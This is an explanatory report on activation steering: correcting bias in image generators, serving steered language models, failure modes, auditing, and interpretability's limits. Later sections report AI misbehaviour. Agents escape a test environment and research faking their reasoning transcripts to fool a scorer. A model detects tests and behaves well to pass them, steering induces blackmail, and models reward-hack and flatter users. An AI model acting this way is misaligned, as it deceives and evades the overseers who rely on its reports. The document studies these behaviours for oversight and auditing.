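The All-in-One Slider's advantage is clearest when it combines edits. Increasing the strength reduced the quality of the ageing edit most, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that age is more entangled with identity than the other attributes. All these scores compare a picture before and after an edit, so they measure how clean the edit is rather than how balanced a set of pictures becomes.

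### Corrections tested on occupations

Researchers have directly tested four other methods for balance. They used different measures, so the table converts their results to the average share of the more common gender, where 50% is an even split.

| Method | Place of the edit | Before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLens | Bottleneck | 90% | 53% | An autoencoder, a classifier and 1,000 generated pictures per attribute |
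| EquiSteer | Cross-attention | 90% | 55% | Contrasting prompts and calibration for each model |
| SAE Debias | Text encoder | 85% | 83% | An autoencoder trained on 257,478 short biographies |
| Spatially Gated Steering | Text encoding, separately for each person | 80% | 75% | A network that locates people; 1.6 to 2.2 times the generation time |

The evaluations also use different occupations and models, so small differences between methods mean little. The figures for Spatially Gated Steering pool all occupations, which lets opposite skews partly cancel.

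Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) developed DiffLens in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck and a small classifier to predict gender from its features. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output and edited only the strongest contributors. They measured imbalance as the distance between the actual shares and equal shares, which for the company's doctors would be √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42.

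The results depended heavily on which features were edited. On a model that generates faces without prompts, editing the most active features raised the imbalance from 0.226 to 0.303, while editing the features that contributed most lowered it to 0.002. Race in Stable Diffusion was harder to correct, with the imbalance falling only from 0.558 to 0.401, whereas fine-tuning reached 0.198. One feature, for people seen from the side, was tied to both age and gender because that pose often appeared in pictures of older men. An auditor can learn from such a feature, but using it to change gender could also change age and pose.

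*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) draws a target gender at random for each picture. It removes the components along both gender directions from the cross-attention output, then adds the target's direction at the strength typical of prompts that state that gender. This avoids having to estimate a shift such as −0.84. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method raised the share of women from 8.1% to 50.0% among doctors, but only from 0.7% to 37.5% among technicians. Two standard measures of picture quality and fit to the prompt barely changed.

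Wu and colleagues' method, SAE Debias, subtracts a separate gender direction for each profession. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the skew fell by less than two percentage points, although they describe the reduction in bias as substantial. They generated only ten pictures per profession, so even a perfectly balanced model would show a skew of about 62% by chance. The corrected model is still far from balanced after allowing for this. In SDXL the skew fell by more than six points, but a score for picture quality and variety dropped from 13.79 to 10.25.

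Another problem is that a single correction pushes everyone in a picture in the same direction. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) measured this effect in FLUX.1, another open model. An earlier method that applies one correction to the whole scene nearly balanced race across all pictures, so it would have passed an audit that only counted faces. But it lowered a score for diversity within each picture from 0.524 to 0.285, where 1 is the maximum.

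The proposed method locates each person early in the denoising process, samples a gender and race for each, and steers the image toward those attributes only within that person's outline. It raised the diversity score to 0.794. In about 89% of comparisons, human raters judged its images more diverse than those from the other methods. It works less well in images with four or more people, especially when they overlap.

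### Auditing across guidance settings

A correction that works at one setting of the generator may fail at another. The most important setting is the guidance scale *w*, which controls how strongly the prompt influences each step:

ε′ = ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ε(c) is the noise the model predicts with the prompt, and ε(∅) is the noise it predicts without it. Changing *w* can change the mix of genders. Testing eight values of *w* with 1,000 pictures each would take 8,000 full generations per prompt.

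*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, September 2026) proposed replacing these generations with a causal abstraction, a simpler model meant to give the same answer as the original to a particular question about an intervention. Here the question is how setting *w* changes the distribution of gender scores. The team decoded the unfinished picture at each of 50 steps and used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how masculine the person looked. A small transformer then learned how the score changes from step to step, so it could simulate scores without producing pictures.

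Two unfinished pictures can have the same score but develop differently, so the simpler model discards relevant information. Rahman and colleagues prove that it can still be used to answer the guidance question if it learns the distribution of score sequences accurately. The proof doesn't cover interventions partway through denoising. The company therefore couldn't use the simpler model to predict the effect of a steering edit, and would have to build a new one for the steered generator.

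The audit estimates the largest gap between the average score and 0.5 at any setting, and allows a gap of 0.10. The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, a correction designed to hold across guidance settings:

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47, fails | 0.16–0.26, fails |
| Librarian | 0.41–0.51, fails | 0.34–0.44, fails |
| Scientist | 0.07–0.17, inconclusive | 0.04–0.14, inconclusive |

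These ranges cover sampling error but not the simpler model's error. At settings outside its training data, its average score for the scientist prompt could be off by up to 0.093, almost as much as the tolerance. The standard model's gaps for lawyers and librarians are too large for an error of that size to change the verdict.

The simpler model takes 0.259 seconds per sample and the full generator takes 5.035, a 19.4-fold difference. But building and validating the simpler model took 6,000 full generations per prompt, and testing it at new settings took another 1,600. The reported ranges match an audit of eight settings with 1,000 samples each, so generating those 8,000 images directly would have taken about as long. The method saves time only when an auditor wants many more samples of the same prompt.

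### Deciding what to aim for

Nearly all these figures depend on an imperfect classifier that sorts pictures by apparent gender or race. Suppose it labels 95% of men but only 85% of women correctly. If the company adjusts its edit until the classifier labels half the doctors as men, only about 44% will look like men. A classifier can also distort the direction. If it relies on hair length, a direction built from its labels may mostly lengthen hair, and the edit will still appear to work when measured with the same classifier.

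Gaintseva and colleagues checked their classifier, CLIP, against GPT-4o. They had compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two people on 600 pictures. CLIP often failed to recognise some racial groups, and its labels made the correction look less effective than it was. The company should label a few hundred pictures by hand before and after the edit, because the classifier's error rates may change.

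The categories are also crude. A generated doctor has no gender beyond what viewers perceive, and the studies above count only men and women and use four or five racial categories. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön acknowledge that broader categories exist and say they limited theirs partly because classifiers are unreliable outside the ones they used.

An even split is only one option. The company might prefer to match the actual share of women among doctors in the country it serves, or to show a higher share if it wants to encourage women to apply for a job. Methods that draw a target for each picture make the share easy to set, since the company can change the odds of the draw.

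Whatever the target, the edit should not override an attribute that the prompt specifies. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) notes that a corrected model often has trouble generating a male doctor on request. EquiSteer has a gate to prevent this. At the first denoising step, the gate measures how strongly the activations align with each gender direction, and it switches the edit off if the result is typical of prompts that state a gender. Requests for male professionals produced men more than 99% of the time with the gate, compared with at most 73% without it. Spatially Gated Steering has no such check and will change the genders even when the prompt is "four male doctors".

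Prompts that imply a gender or race without stating it are harder to handle. In February 2024, Google paused image generation of people in Gemini, its AI assistant, after users received pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Latent steering did not cause the inaccurate pictures of soldiers.

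A steering vector applied to every prompt could cause the same mistake, and a gate calibrated on phrases such as "a male doctor" may not detect "a German soldier in 1943". The company should therefore test neutral prompts, explicit requests for each gender, and historical scenes or named people separately. It only needs pictures for its help pages, so it could avoid most of the risk by applying the correction only to a short list of occupations.

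## Running a hand-adjusted model in production

An edit that passes its tests must still run for many customers at once on software built for speed, and it must keep working as the model and its users change. The company will find few examples from other companies to follow.

### What is known about real use

Golden Gate Claude, the best-known steered model, was open to the public for one day in May 2024. Anthropic made it by turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and it brought the bridge into almost any conversation. It showed that a large provider could serve a steered model to the public, but visitors came to watch it misbehave, and nobody relied on its answers.

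Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a public tool from an expense-management software company. Visitors name a concept and chat with a model steered towards it. Ramp Labs calls the project experimental and says it earns no revenue. Its engineers started with Qwen 2.5 7B and picked three steering strengths that worked for one concept, but the same strengths could ruin replies when they steered towards another. When steered too strongly, Qwen switched to Chinese mid-answer.

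The settings used for Qwen steered Gemma 3 27B far too strongly, so Gemma needed a new search, which used 1,280 test replies. Steering five layers spaced through the middle of the model produced no unusable replies, even at the highest strength tested. Steering 12 adjacent late layers at a lower strength made 83% of replies unusable. The test covered only four concepts and eight prompts, but it suggests that changing models can undo much of the calibration.

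*The Assistant Axis*, which introduced activation capping, leaves production use as an open problem.

The closest thing to confirmed commercial use dates from June 2026. In the original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would use methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" to limit the model's help with building frontier language models. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not specify which of the three methods it was using. Users would not have known when the limits applied. After protests, Anthropic gave up the hidden version within about a day of release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers that openly pass such requests to another model or block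 them, so steering vectors, if they were used at all, probably ran for only days.

The word "steering" can mislead because it sometimes refers to prompting. Anthropic uses "response steering" for a production safeguard that adds instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier suspects, for example, an attempt to write spam.

No company appears to have confirmed publicly that it routinely steers the activations of a commercial assistant. Some may do so without announcing it.

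### Why fast serving software gets in the way

In a research notebook, a steering edit is a few lines of code that run whenever the model reaches the chosen layer. Commercial serving software has no obvious place for those lines. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains the obstacles in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program.

One obstacle is that ordinary code inserted between two layers doesn't run when vLLM replays a CUDA graph, a recording of the model's sequence of GPU operations made in advance. vLLM replays this recording for each new step to avoid the delay of launching every operation separately.

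The server also batches requests from different customers together. If one customer has just sent a 500-token message while two others are halfway through receiving replies, the server may process all 502 tokens as one block of numbers, with a row for each token. An edit meant for one of the two waiting customers must change only that customer's row, which may be in a different position at the next step.

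A third shortcut, FlashAttention, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the attention scores. This hinders tools that rely on those scores to show which earlier tokens the model used, but it doesn't prevent adding a vector.

ORIGAMI builds edits and probes into the recorded graph. It keeps a table with one bit for each pair of customer request and tool, and each tool reads the table to find the rows it may act on. For tools that need attention scores, it substitutes a version of FlashAttention that saves only the large scores. The overheads below are relative to vLLM without any such tools, and the last three rows are all for steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

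| What runs | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| One steering or monitoring tool, average over nine tools and four models | 1.84% lower throughput |
| Six tools at once | 9.7% lower throughput |
| SAE on one layer | 2.6% to 9.1% more time per token |
| SAEs on five layers | 13.5% to 42.8% more time per token |
| Steering with ORIGAMI | 1.2% more time per token |
| Steering with NNsight, a research tool | 154% more time per token |
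| Steering with TransformerLens, a research tool | 443% more time per token |

Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid a simple edit. SAEs still slow the server, partly because they take up memory it could use to handle more requests. In one test on a 70-billion-parameter model, removing five SAEs raised the number of requests served at once from 35 to about 50. The company can avoid this slowdown by using the SAE only before deployment, as *CorrSteer* does. These tests measured speed, often with random vectors, so they don't show whether the edits improved any replies.

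IBM's plug-in for vLLM works similarly. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, distinguish passive programming, which records activations without changing the reply, from active programming, which changes the activations. Each model has a configuration file that lists the layers, the strength and the location of the vector, and a single request can override these settings. The November 2026 version keeps the recorded graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown as small but give no figure.

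A large model's weights don't fit on a single chip, so they are split across several. Usually, each chip computes a partial output for a layer, and the chips then add these together. If four chips each add αv before that sum, the total edit is 4αv instead of αv. To get the intended edit, either every chip must add αv once to its own copy of the sum, or only one chip must add it beforehand.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered models of up to 70 billion parameters across four GPUs without extra passes through the model. They report recording activations up to 41 times faster than with an older method that they rebuilt, but this figure doesn't measure how much time steering adds. Blum and colleagues also ran their tools on a 123-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs.

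Servers save their work on text that many requests share, such as a system prompt, and reuse it. ORIGAMI can't yet apply different tools to requests that share this saved work, so to compare customers who get the steered model with those who don't, the company would do best to put the two groups on separate servers.

### How an edit fails after release

A model update can make the vector out of date. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) steers a model to improve its performance in a chosen language, using an edit that is specific to one model version, tokenizer and exact insertion point. If any of these changes, the edit has to be recalculated. Some vectors still work after an update, as Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector did after fine-tuning, but the company can't count on this. If the flattery direction in the new model has a cosine of 0.5 with the old one, an edit of −2 lowers flattery by only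 1, and most of the edit goes into other attributes.

Customers would notice this as flattery returning, perhaps with some new oddity. They would notice the same thing if a software update had stopped the edit from running. The company can tell the two causes apart by sending a fixed test message every hour and logging the component along *v* just before and just after the edit. With the basic edit and a vector of length one, the difference should equal α. A difference of zero means the edit isn't running. If the difference is right but flattery has still returned, the vector no longer controls flattery.

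Edits that pass their tests individually can still fail when combined. In the opening example, an edit of −2 along the flattery direction lowered flattery from 2 to 0 and warmth from 2 to 0.8. Suppose another team notices the colder tone and adds 1.2 along the warmth direction. Warmth returns to 2, but flattery rises to 0.72 because the directions overlap. This result can be predicted from the geometry, but such predictions can be wrong. Hewitt found two vectors that each worked alone but whose sum steered towards an unrelated task.

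The order of edits also matters when one of them is conditional. Capping a reading of 3 at 2 and then raising it by 1 gives 3, but raising it first and then capping it gives 2. If the company can switch six edits on separately, the assistant has 64 possible versions, including the one with no edits. The company should allow only the few combinations it has tested.

Effects can also build up over a long conversation. Each steered reply becomes part of the text the model reads next, so a small push towards bluntness can make the next reply blunter still. Herbster and colleagues found the most repetition in long conversations when they steered every token equally. An overall average can hide this buildup. If 10% of replies come after the tenth turn, a fault in 30% of those replies raises the overall fault rate by only 3 percentage points. Plotting each score against the turn number would show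 the change.

Some customers will write messages unlike any in the test set. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* notes that a fixed choice of layers can make a correct answer wrong. Complaints are likely to cluster, for instance in one language or around a newly launched product, while average performance stays good. The company can look for such clusters by recording the share of messages whose activation before the edit falls outside the range seen in testing. A rise in that share is a reason to collect new test messages, even if nobody has complained yet.

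The hardest failure to see is an edit that hides a symptom but leaves its cause. For example, the assistant might stop calling questions brilliant but still agree with a customer's mistaken reading of the contract. A similar problem appears in work on "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those methods change the model's weights, so this is not direct evidence about steering.

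An edit can even stop the company's monitoring from detecting flattery. If the edit removes the component along *v*, a probe that reads the same direction immediately afterwards will return zero for every reply, so the probe has to read the activation before the edit. The company should also run the unedited model on a sample of recent messages each month. If its replies are more flattering than they used to be, the underlying problem is growing and the edit is hiding it.

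### Two production changes that went wrong

No public record describes a steering edit failing in commercial use, but two incidents from spring 2025 show how other behavioural changes failed. One change had gone through a review, while the other had bypassed it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, praising poor ideas and endorsing users' doubts and anger. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of these good results. One suspected cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

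OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. The update had gone through a staged release, but the trial measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Customer satisfaction would be an equally poor measure of success for the company with the flattering assistant.

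On May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to xAI, the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

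When Grok's prompt was altered, a review process existed but the system didn't enforce it. The same could happen with a steering edit. In vLLM Hook, someone could change the assistant's character by pointing a configuration file at a different vector. A colleague could have seen the problem by reading the altered Grok prompt, but nobody can tell that a vector promotes a political view by reading its several thousand numbers. A reviewer of a steering edit therefore has to examine how the vector was made and how the edited model behaves.

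Both companies could return to a known earlier state. OpenAI's experience also suggests having a quick partial fix ready, since the prompt change took effect before the full rollback.

### A procedure for each change

The company could require the following for every edit, including a change of strength:

1. **A named owner.** One person answers for the edit, and a different person approves it. The serving system should refuse any vector or setting without that approval.
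2. **A written purpose.** "Reduce unearned praise in replies to complaints, without reducing agreement with customers who are right" is specific enough to test. The record should also explain why a prompt wasn't enough.
3. **Tests with limits set in advance.** The company runs its pre-release tests on the exact combination of model, software and edits that customers will use. If experienced staff say that the replies feel wrong, the release waits until someone has found out why.
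4. **A limited release.** The edit goes first to about 1% of customers, and each customer stays in the same group throughout. If the assistant writes 100,000 replies a day, that gives 1,000 steered ones, so the company should wait at least three days to catch a serious fault that affects one reply in 1,000. Someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears.
5. **Logging.** Each reply's record identifies the model, the software version, the vector, the layer, the strength and the reading before and after the edit. Without this, the company can't work out later which replies a faulty edit affected.
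6. **An expiry date.** The edit lapses after, say, three months or at the next model update, whichever comes first, unless the owner repeats the tests. The review should start a few weeks earlier, because switching an edit off is also a change in behaviour.
7. **A rehearsed rollback.** Staff on duty can switch the edit off without asking the owner, and they have practised doing so.

Software such as ORIGAMI makes rollback quick. It switches a tool off in microseconds, while restarting the server took 28 to 60 seconds in Blum and colleagues' tests. But conversations already in progress don't return to normal at once. The server's cached computations for earlier tokens still reflect the edit, so the server has to discard and redo them. The steered replies also remain in the transcript, where they can influence later ones. After a serious fault, the company should start those conversations over.

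This is a lot of work for one adjustment, though some of it would also be needed for a prompt. Steering adds to the work because staff can't read the vector and may have to rebuild it for every new model.

### Reading attributes without changing them

The company could also read the activations without changing them. There is better evidence of real use for this than for adjusting them. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse in its public Gemini service. They also cite Anthropic's trials, on production traffic, of a system that runs more elaborate probes only on suspicious requests. Probes need upkeep too, since Google found that it had to use different ones as the inputs changed.

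Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three sets of tasks. Their definition is broad enough to include copying a remembered solution, so these figures don't mean that the models deliberately cheated most of the time.

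Goodfire applied difference of means to simple invented coding examples to find a direction for the behaviour. The ordinary web texts furthest along that direction included passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about a program that hid information in order to cheat. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes also worked well on data far from their training data. It suggests using them to pause a suspicious run or to find badly designed tasks before training continues. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells interpretability tools, so buyers should test the probes on their own data.

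Probing for flattery would raise a different problem, because serious flattery may be rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies contain it, and that a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged replies are real cases. If the company generates each flagged reply again with a stricter prompt, the 495 false alarms add some computing time and a short delay. Using the same probe to trigger a steering edit would alter 495 replies that didn't need correcting.

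Reading with a probe delays each reply, because the company must hold it back until the probe has finished, while many chat services display words as the model writes them. Steering works as the model writes and needs no second attempt. For a customer-service assistant, though, a delay of a few seconds is usually a smaller risk than an untested change to the reply. The company should start with a probe and a better prompt, and steer only if the second attempts are still flattering or become too frequent.

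## What steering makes transparent, and to whom

The company can now detect flattery in its assistant's activations and turn it down if a better prompt isn't enough. Supporters of such methods often say that they make AI more transparent, which can mean four things. Named attributes may let people see what a model is doing, and steering may prove that an attribute they found causes the behavior. A steering edit may be easier to inspect and undo than retrained weights. Outsiders may also be able to use all this to hold a developer to account. Any of these can be true for the developer, who has the activations, without being true for a customer, who sees only text.

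### Reading what a model is doing

Activations are worth reading because the text a model writes can be a poor record of what it did. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The agents had researched how to fake or delete those transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its report never mentions activations, but a server's log of them would have given the investigators evidence that the agents hadn't written.

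But they might not have been able to interpret such a log, because anyone who reads activations through a dictionary sees only the attributes it contains. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), where the first number tracks politeness and the second tracks a hidden preference for one supplier. A dictionary with only the politeness direction reconstructs it as (3, 0). The squared error is 1 out of a total squared length of 10, so the dictionary explains 90% of the activation, and its one label is correct. An auditor would see a good score but no sign of the preference.

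Real dictionaries leave gaps of this kind. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the reconstruction error is significant and "shows no signs of going away". They also don't know how small it would have to be for an auditor to rely on the result.

An incomplete search is much better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. If one model in ten has a hidden fault, and a search finds it half the time but also flags 5% of sound models, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 5.5%. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". So the company should not tell customers that there is no hidden preference just because its dictionary shows no sign of one.

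### Whether a successful push proves the reading

Some steering experiments identify a cause. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly. When researchers added a sentence suggesting the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that harm-detection features combined with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

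This is strong evidence because the refusal feature was already active when the model gave wrong answers, lowering it removed most of the effect, and the researchers had traced how it worked. Most steering results have less support. Suppose a later layer computes flattery as *a* + *b*, and that in ordinary replies *a* varies while *b* is always zero. Raising *b* by 2 adds flattery, and lowering *b* by 2 in a reply where *a* = 2 removes all of it. A vector along *b* would therefore pass a test that steers in both directions, although the unsteered model never uses *b*. The vector for a sceptical role that reduced Gemma's sycophancy may have worked this way.

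The company can catch this case by checking whether the direction is active in ordinary flattering replies. But a direction can be active and correctly labelled and still have no effect on the reply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which presents its results as preliminary, describes two features that both fired when researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Both seemed to be about the colour green. Turning the first down changed the answer to "Red", but turning the second down changed nothing. When the researchers asked for the colour code for green instead, turning the second down changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

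The two features differed in which later features they affected. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features by how likely each was to change a given answer. They scored the position of the right feature from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last), so random ranking would average 0.5. With the usual information about when a feature fires and which words it promotes, the score was 0.446. Adding information about connections to later features improved it to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

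In an example from the same update, steering produced behaviour that the unsteered model didn't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised a blackmail scenario as a test and refused to take part, but turning up one feature related to desperation made it commit blackmail.

Failed steering attempts are hard to interpret too, because later layers sometimes compensate for an edit. Researchers call this self-repair. If one part of a model normally adds 3 to the score of an answer, and later layers add back 2 when that part is switched off, the measured effect is only 1. An auditor would then conclude that the part hardly matters. Nanda and colleagues give self-repair as one reason interventions don't yield clean information about causes.

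### Two laboratories change course

For years, many researchers hoped to avoid these problems by fully reverse-engineering models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up this goal in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, looks for a measurable stand-in (a proxy task), and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering.

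Nanda and colleagues say they were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models working through long tasks with tools. The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations using few features. It learned more after switching to practical tests. For example, the researchers had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but they were mostly wrong. They still think SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommend a purpose-built data set when the target is known.

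Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

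The audit would have been badly misleading without steering, so the result is valuable even though nobody fully understood the model. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify that such an edit works by reducing the model's awareness of the test. An edit that damaged the model's judgment could also raise the rate. The 8% is a good reason to distrust the original 0%, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

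In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher criticizes the change of direction, arguing that choosing projects by their expected benefits within ten years discourages the curiosity behind major discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the researcher argues, could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and call it one bet among several.

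Anthropic made a similar change a year later. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial explanations had grown. OpenAI, for instance, had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

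Translating activations into text had worked better, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is the best available guide to how far a developer should trust a reading today, because Anthropic has full access to its own models and an interest in showing that its methods work, yet still uses these tools only alongside other safeguards.

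### Inspecting and undoing an edit

Retraining can change every weight in a model, whereas steering Llama-3.1-8B at one layer takes only a vector of 4,096 numbers and a strength. Setting the strength to zero restores the original model exactly. A colleague can also see from the configuration that an edit exists, when someone added it and how strong it is, which they couldn't see from a file of retrained weights.

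Steering's advantage over retraining is smaller than it looks, because a developer that keeps a copy of the old weights can undo retraining just as exactly, though more slowly. A reviewer also still has to test what a steering edit does, as with a retrained model.

An edit can also stop being separate. In some models, the last step of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* and adds a fixed list of numbers *c*, called a bias. Adding a steering vector to the result gives

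Wx + c + αv = Wx + (c + αv)

The developer could therefore save c + αv as the new bias and delete the steering code. The model would write the same replies, but it would no longer have a separate setting for the steering strength. Somebody could find the change by comparing the old and new weights, but would have no reason to suspect one if they had only the new weights. The edit is easy to inspect only because the developer chose to keep it separate and record it.

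Steering can be harder for people outside the company to notice than a prompt. Users sometimes trick a chatbot into repeating its hidden instructions, but a steering vector adds no words to the model's context for the chatbot to repeat.

### What outsiders can tell from outputs

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, examines what this means for outside auditors of commercial models. Camargo's main concern is a provider that quietly adjusts its assistant to favour a political view or a paying brand. In the commercial case, which Camargo calls Probability Placement, the recommendation seems to be the assistant's own opinion, and nothing marks it as an advertisement.

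An outsider may be able to detect such a preference but can't generally tell where it comes from. Suppose a model would recommend brands A and B equally often, and the provider wants A to appear 70% of the time. It can adjust the score *s* of each answer *w* by

s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

where P is the original probability and Q is the desired one. The score of A rises by log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34, and the score of B falls by 0.51. After the model converts scores to probabilities, A has 0.5 × 1.4 = 70% and B has 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Another provider could train a model to give 70% and 30% without any adjustment. Both services would produce the same recommendations equally often, so collecting more replies would never reveal which one had changed its scores.

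For adjustments to the final scores, Camargo proves that this works for any desired probabilities, as long as the provider doesn't need an answer that the original model would never give. Camargo extends the argument to steering, prompts and retrieved documents without a separate proof. For simple steering, though, the bias example shows the same thing exactly, because the steered model and the model with the altered bias are the same function.

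An auditor with more than outputs can do better. Camargo suggests running the same prompts through the live service and a reference copy of the model, then measuring the gap between their answers. One measure is the total variation distance:

½ Σ |P_live(w) − P_reference(w)|

In the example it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the reference rate is known to be 50%, about 50 replies give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with a standard test. Detecting a rise to 52% with the same probability takes about 4,900 replies, so a broad audit could easily miss a small preference on one topic. Camargo therefore recommends checking whether the gaps cluster around particular brands, political subjects, regions or types of account. Auditors can also ask the model to compare A with B and then B with A, to separate a real preference from an effect of word order.

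A gap shows that the live service differs from the reference, but the provider may have an innocent reason, such as updating the model, adding a system prompt or changing how it samples words. The method also requires a trustworthy reference, which outsiders have for open models but would have to get from the developer for closed ones.

Camargo also proposes that the provider sign a statement containing digital fingerprints of the weights, the steering and sampling settings, and the serving code. Secure hardware would certify that these were the versions running, and a log would record every change. An auditor could then tell whether the settings had changed since an evaluation. But the fingerprint of a steering vector doesn't show whether the vector is fair, so somebody independent would still need to examine the edit.

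Camargo's paper shows that undisclosed steering is possible but, as Camargo explicitly notes, doesn't show that any major provider does it. The closest known case is the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which the public learned about from Anthropic's own system card and didn't have to infer from the model's answers.

### What outsiders can see now

Anyone can download an open-weight model, look for directions in it and repeat a published steering experiment. Most of the evidence about steering comes from such models. But nobody can tell from open weights what a particular service adds when it runs them. The company with the flattering assistant could close much of this gap by publishing its steering vector, layer and strength. Outsiders could then build the reference themselves and compare it with the live assistant, if they also had its system prompt and other settings.

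Outsiders depend on invitations to examine closed models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four organisations that would examine its work from inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's account of their tasks. Two of the organisations have published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

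| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Can sample versions of the model and read training and monitoring records |
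| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; takes no payment |

OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the public learns. It can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, though Apollo Research says OpenAI can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or its team establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both organisations may explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

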